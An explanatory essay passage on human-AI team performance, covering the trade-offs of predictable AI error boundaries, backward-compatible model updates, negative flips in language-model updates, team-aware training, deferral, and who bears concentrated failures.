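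(1 − a/b) × (1 + g/L)

For Model B to be the better choice, a user needs to override more than about 42% of its failures with the original payoffs, or about 67% with the smaller penalty. As the penalty grows, this threshold falls towards a third but never below it, because a user who overrides less than a third of Model B's failures accepts more bad advice from it than she would from Model A. If wrong advice costs less than 2 cents, Model A is the better choice even for someone who knows exactly where Model B fails.

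If the user also rejects a tenth of Model B's correct advice, she has to catch about 56% of its failures, instead of 42%, to do better with Model B. She also needs time to learn. Suppose she accepts all of Model B's advice until she discovers the region where it fails, and makes no mistakes afterwards. Over 100 cases, she does better with Model B only if she discovers the region by about case 58. The worker whose game Bansal and colleagues describe made most of her wrong decisions before round 45, so she might have done slightly better with Model B.

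Outside the game, people who override an AI can be wrong too. With CAJA's stakes, a wrong decision leaves the user 20 cents worse off than a right one. A user who overrides all of Model B's failures still does better than with Model A if she gets more than about 53% of those cases right.

### A more accurate update that made teams worse

The closest thing to a direct test of this trade-off is an experiment on updates by Bansal and colleagues. Workers played CAJA for 150 rounds. At round 75, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was 85% accurate instead of 80%, and divided the workers into three groups:

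- For one group, the failure rule stayed the same.
- For another, the new rule was compatible with the old one. For example, Marvin had failed on blue squares and now failed only on small blue squares.
- For the rest, the new rule was incompatible, because Marvin now failed on some objects that it had previously labelled correctly.

The compatible and incompatible rules both had three conditions, so their length can't explain why one group did better than the other. The researchers also compared the results with those of workers whose Marvin never changed.

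Workers did better after a compatible update than with no update, but after an incompatible update they did worse than with the old, less accurate Marvin. Their performance dropped at the update and then stabilised as they learned the new rule.

The payoffs made this result likely. A worker who knows the rule perfectly earns 3.2 cents per round when Marvin is 80% accurate and 3.4 cents when it is 85% accurate, so the update can earn her at most 15 cents more over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting a single wrong label costs her 16 cents compared with pressing compute. If she accepts even one wrong label before she suspects that the rule has changed, she would have been better off with the old version.

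An incompatible update could still pay off if it is accurate enough and stays in use long enough. If the update earns a worker an extra 0.2 cents per round, the worker needs 80 rounds to recover the loss from each new mistake. A worker who makes five mistakes while learning the new rule needs 400 rounds to break even.

A compatible update is much less risky. Suppose blue squares still make up 20% of the objects, but Marvin now fails only on the small ones. A worker who keeps overriding Marvin on all blue squares still earns 3.2 cents per round. If she notices that Marvin has become reliable on large blue squares, she earns more.

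### Measuring compatibility and training for it

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, also proposed a way to train more compatible classifiers. They start from a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

A fully compatible update scores 1. This standard is stricter than any one user needs, because new errors can't surprise her on cases where she never trusted the AI. But a developer with thousands of users can't track when each of them trusts the AI.

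The researchers calculated the score for classifiers that predicted whether offenders would commit another crime, whether borrowers would fail to repay, and whether patients would die in hospital. For each task, they trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, using logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and then a small neural network. They averaged the results over 500 runs. The table gives the AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases.

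| Classifier | Data | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Recidivism | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Mortality | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Recidivism | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Mortality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

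Every new version ranked cases better than the old one, but each also made many new errors. The lowest score was 0.40, so that new classifier was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one got right. This score is surprisingly low, because it would equal the new classifier's accuracy if the two made their errors independently, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.77 would normally be right more than 40% of the time.

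A high score doesn't guarantee that users are safe. When the doctor's readmission classifier improves from 95% to 98% accuracy, the new version errs on only 2% of patients, so the score is about 0.98 even if all its errors are new. But if a tenth of the patients are elderly and all the errors fall on them, the classifier is wrong about one in five elderly patients, the group for which the doctor trusts it most.

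To make updates more compatible, the researchers added a penalty called dissonance to the usual training objective. Training normally minimises a loss, L, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right answer. Dissonance, D, equals this loss on cases the old version got right and zero on all others. The new objective is

L + λD

where λ sets how much compatibility matters. With λ = 1, an error on a case the old version got right counts twice as much as the same error elsewhere.

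They also tried training the new classifier to imitate the old one's probabilities, either on every case or only where the old one was right. Both methods worked less well, partly because the old classifier's probabilities were poor. With the simpler penalty, developers could gain some compatibility while losing almost no accuracy, but high compatibility could require a much larger loss. The researchers tested this penalty only on data. The updates that CAJA workers experienced used rules the researchers wrote by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether workers would benefit from the partial compatibility that retraining achieves.

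### New errors in language models

Updates to language models also introduce new errors, which researchers call negative flips. *FlipGuard* (2024) addresses flips that occur when developers train a model on human preferences. It also reviews several other ways to reduce flips, such as using the old model to choose among the new model's candidate answers. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% in some updates. The rates were high for summaries partly because even a small drop in a summary's score counts as a flip. An add-on trained for compatibility reduced flips on multiple-choice tasks and mostly preserved the update's gains.

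*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of small open models on six tests. The share of previously correct answers that became wrong ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%, which corresponds to compatibility scores between 0.97 and 0.45. The highest share came from an update to a Mistral model, tested on competition maths, even though its overall accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points.

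Some of these flips wouldn't disrupt a user's mental model. On one multiple-choice test, the old models got only 28% to 42% of the questions right, and flips were most common on the questions where those models had been least confident. Some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A user couldn't have learned to rely on those, so losing them lowers accuracy but doesn't contradict anything she knew.

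Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model, in trials that involved no users. Accuracy clearly improved in only one of the three trials, by 1.8 points, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly. They chose the warning signal for each trial after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse.

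### Training an AI for its team

Some researchers have tried to build teamwork into training from the start. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, assume that the AI shows a confidence score with each recommendation and that the user either accepts it or solves the case herself. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. Solving the case costs her λ in effort, and she gets it right with probability a. She should then accept only if the AI's confidence is at least

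a − λ / (1 + β)

In units of 4 cents, CAJA's payoffs correspond to β = 4, λ = 1 and a = 1. These values give a threshold of 0.8, which matches the accuracy above which accepting Marvin's advice is profitable.

Below the confidence threshold, the AI's accuracy doesn't matter because the user ignores its advice. The researchers therefore trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected reward, even if this meant more errors in cases the user would solve herself. In principle, this gives her a very short rule for when the AI is likely to fail, such as "confidence below 75%", which she doesn't have to work out from the features of each case.

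The results were mixed. For a logistic regression model that predicted deaths in hospital, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.7%, while expected reward rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But the reward calculated from actual right and wrong decisions fell from 0.800 to 0.765. This second measure fell on all four real datasets, for both kinds of classifier tested.

The two measures can move in opposite directions because expected reward depends on the AI's stated confidence. With β = 1, a correct recommendation counts as 0.6 if the AI is 80% confident and as 0.98 if it is 99% confident, although the user receives 1 in both cases. Training can therefore raise expected reward by making the AI more confident, without increasing the number of correct decisions.

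On one credit dataset, the classifier learned to be uncertain about everything, which left all the work to the user. The researchers suggest that an AI adviser may not be worth using in some settings. But the team's actual reward with the original classifier was 0.575, compared with 0.5 for a person working alone, so the new training removed a benefit that the original classifier had provided.

No people took part in these tests, and real users may not follow a confidence threshold. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, instead assume that people follow their own judgment when they feel confident. When people are unsure, they accept the AI's advice with a probability that depends on how often it agrees with them in the cases where they are confident. An AI may therefore lose influence by correcting a confident user, even if it is right.

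They tested this model on images of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. An AI trained for the team was less accurate alone than a standard AI (65.0% compared with 69.9%), but its team was more accurate (70.9% compared with 69.1%). This is the kind of trade-off Bansal and colleagues had in mind, although the gain is small.

A combination of two models did best. The researchers trained one to agree with people and the other to help where people were unsure, then showed people the advice of whichever model was more confident. Together, the people and the combination reached 75.1% accuracy. The combination alone reached 82.6%, which was higher than the standard AI alone, so better teamwork did not require giving up accuracy here.

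The researchers simulated the teams using data on how people had labelled 500 of the images. The simulated users followed the same behavioural model that the AI was trained for, which favours the researchers' method. Real users might trust an AI for other reasons. An AI trained to agree with confident people will also sometimes confirm their mistakes.

### Simpler models and declared gaps

Neither approach aims to give an AI a simple error boundary in terms of features that users can see. Bansal and colleagues mention tree regularisation as something developers might build on. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Beyond Sparsity* to make neural networks easier to follow. During training, software repeatedly builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, that imitates the network's predictions. It penalises the network if the tree needs many questions for an average case.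 The number of questions doesn't change smoothly as the network changes, so a second network learns to estimate it, and training uses that estimate.

On sepsis and HIV data, networks trained in this way were more accurate than ordinary decision trees and simpler than networks trained with standard penalties. But forcing a network to resemble one small tree can greatly increase its errors on some tasks. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) therefore allows a separate tree for each region of the data that experts consider distinct, such as surgical and non-surgical intensive care.

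The technique simplifies a network's decision boundary, but the error boundary can remain as complex as before. To simplify the error boundary, a developer could train the tree to predict the network's mistakes instead of its answers, and penalise the network when that tree needs many questions. Wu and colleagues measure simplicity by the length of the tree, so their results don't show whether users would find the network's errors easier to predict.

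A developer who can describe the failure region can take the more direct approach of making the AI abstain there. If Model B gives no advice on small circles, its user earns 3.4 cents per case from the start, without learning anything. In a related method called "learning to defer", the AI learns during training which cases to hand to a person.

Whether the AI should abstain depends on the user's stakes as well as its error rate. If a user gains 4 cents when the advice is right and loses 16 cents when it is wrong, the advice is worth accepting up to an error rate of 20%. If the loss is only 4 cents, that limit rises to 50%. An AI that is wrong about 30% of small circles should therefore withhold advice on them from users who face the larger loss and give it to the others. A developer who tells users where the AI errs and how often, instead of only withholding advice, lets them decide for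 themselves.

Like on-screen warnings, deferral can't replace a user's mental model when the software lacks the information that the failure rule depends on. Bansal and colleagues also point out that users form mental models even of systems that never defer, so the two approaches can work together. In both their paper and that of Amin and colleagues, the choice is left to the user, and neither team tested abstention with people.

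### Can a boundary be both simple and regular?

Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that making an error boundary simpler may also make it more random.

Suppose an AI makes 15 errors in 100 cases, ten on red squares and five on small circles. With CAJA's original payoffs, a user who knows about both groups earns $3.40, and one who knows only about the red squares earns $2.60. Now suppose the developer simplifies the AI so that it still makes ten errors on red squares but makes the other five at random. A user who knows the new rule perfectly averages about $2.60. Simplifying the AI therefore helps a user only if the original rule was so complicated that she would have missed the red squares too.

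The right choice therefore depends on how much of the longer rule users can learn. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a tool that records and summarises an AI's failures could help people cope with a slightly more complex error boundary. Such a tool might be cheaper than retraining the AI, and it wouldn't make any errors more random.

### Would a good confidence score be enough?

Users might not need to learn where an AI fails if its confidence scores are accurate and are lower in the cases where it is more likely to be wrong. A score, like trust, can be well calibrated without having this second property, called resolution. If Model B reports 85% confidence in every case, its scores don't distinguish small circles from anything else.

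Current scores only partly do this. Sheng and Lu tested how well a new model's confidence identified answers that had become wrong after an update. On one multiple-choice test, when they considered only questions the old model had answered correctly, it ranked a new error as riskier than another case 82–85% of the time. But a user doesn't know which questions those are, and when the researchers included every question, the figure fell to 59–63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

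People also have trouble interpreting probabilities, and a confidence score can't reflect what only the user knows. Bansal and colleagues see confidence scores and predictable errors as complementary, since simple error boundaries may make the scores easier to calibrate.

### Who bears the predictable failures?

Concentrating an AI's errors in one region can also concentrate them on one group of people. Suppose Models A and B advise doctors, and Model B fails on every patient over 80, who make up 15% of the total, and on no one else. Doctors who override 42% of its failures do as well overall as they would with Model A. But bad advice still affects 58% of the patients over 80. If Model A's errors are evenly spread, they affect only 10% of patients in any group. Doctors would have to override at least 90% of Model B's failures to protect patients over 80 equally well.

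A developer should therefore look at the results for each group as well as the total. Abstaining would stop the AI from giving these patients bad advice, but they would then depend on the doctor's unaided judgment.

Methods that adapt advice to users can raise a similar problem. Amin and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulation of college admissions, in which evaluators are confident about privileged applicants and less sure about underprivileged ones. An AI trained to agree with evaluators advises on the privileged applicants, and an AI trained for accuracy advises on the underprivileged ones. In the basic simulation, evaluators are always right about privileged applicants. If real evaluators overrated those applicants, the AI trained to agree with evaluators would learn to overrate them too.

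People can also exploit predictable failures. If a lender's AI always underestimates the risk of loans for a certain purpose, dishonest applicants who learn this can claim that purpose. Telling only the lender's staff about the failure reduces the danger, but applicants may still discover it by trial and error. With a public chatbot, the users who need to know its weaknesses are often the same people who might abuse them. In such cases, blocking or fixing the failure is safer than relying on users to override it.

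### Can users keep up with strong models?

As AI systems improve, users have less to gain from learning where the systems fail and fewer chances to learn it. Suppose Model A is 98% accurate and Model B 97%. The ratio of their error rates is the same as before, so with the original payoffs, a user still has to override about 42% of Model B's failures before it becomes the better choice. But even if she knows exactly when Model B fails, she now earns only 0.28 cents more per case than with Model A, compared with 1.4 cents more in the original example.

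She also sees only three failures in every 100 cases. If she needs to see three failures to find the region and handles ten cases a week, she will take about ten weeks to learn it. Developers may replace the model soon afterwards. Among the models Sheng and Lu compared, Qwen2.5 came out about three months after Qwen2.

Users may not realise that an update has made their knowledge of an AI out of date. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Users also learn slowly from what they see. Across 3,430 revisions in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people changed their estimates of an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but by only about half as much as the evidence justified. They were estimating accuracy within a task, and learning a new failure region is probably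 harder.

Compatible updates would help users keep using what they have learned. Developers could also let users stay on an old version, or tell them what has changed. But Bansal and colleagues warn that experts may not have time to relearn a system after every update, and that developers often can't summarise the changes in a form people can understand.
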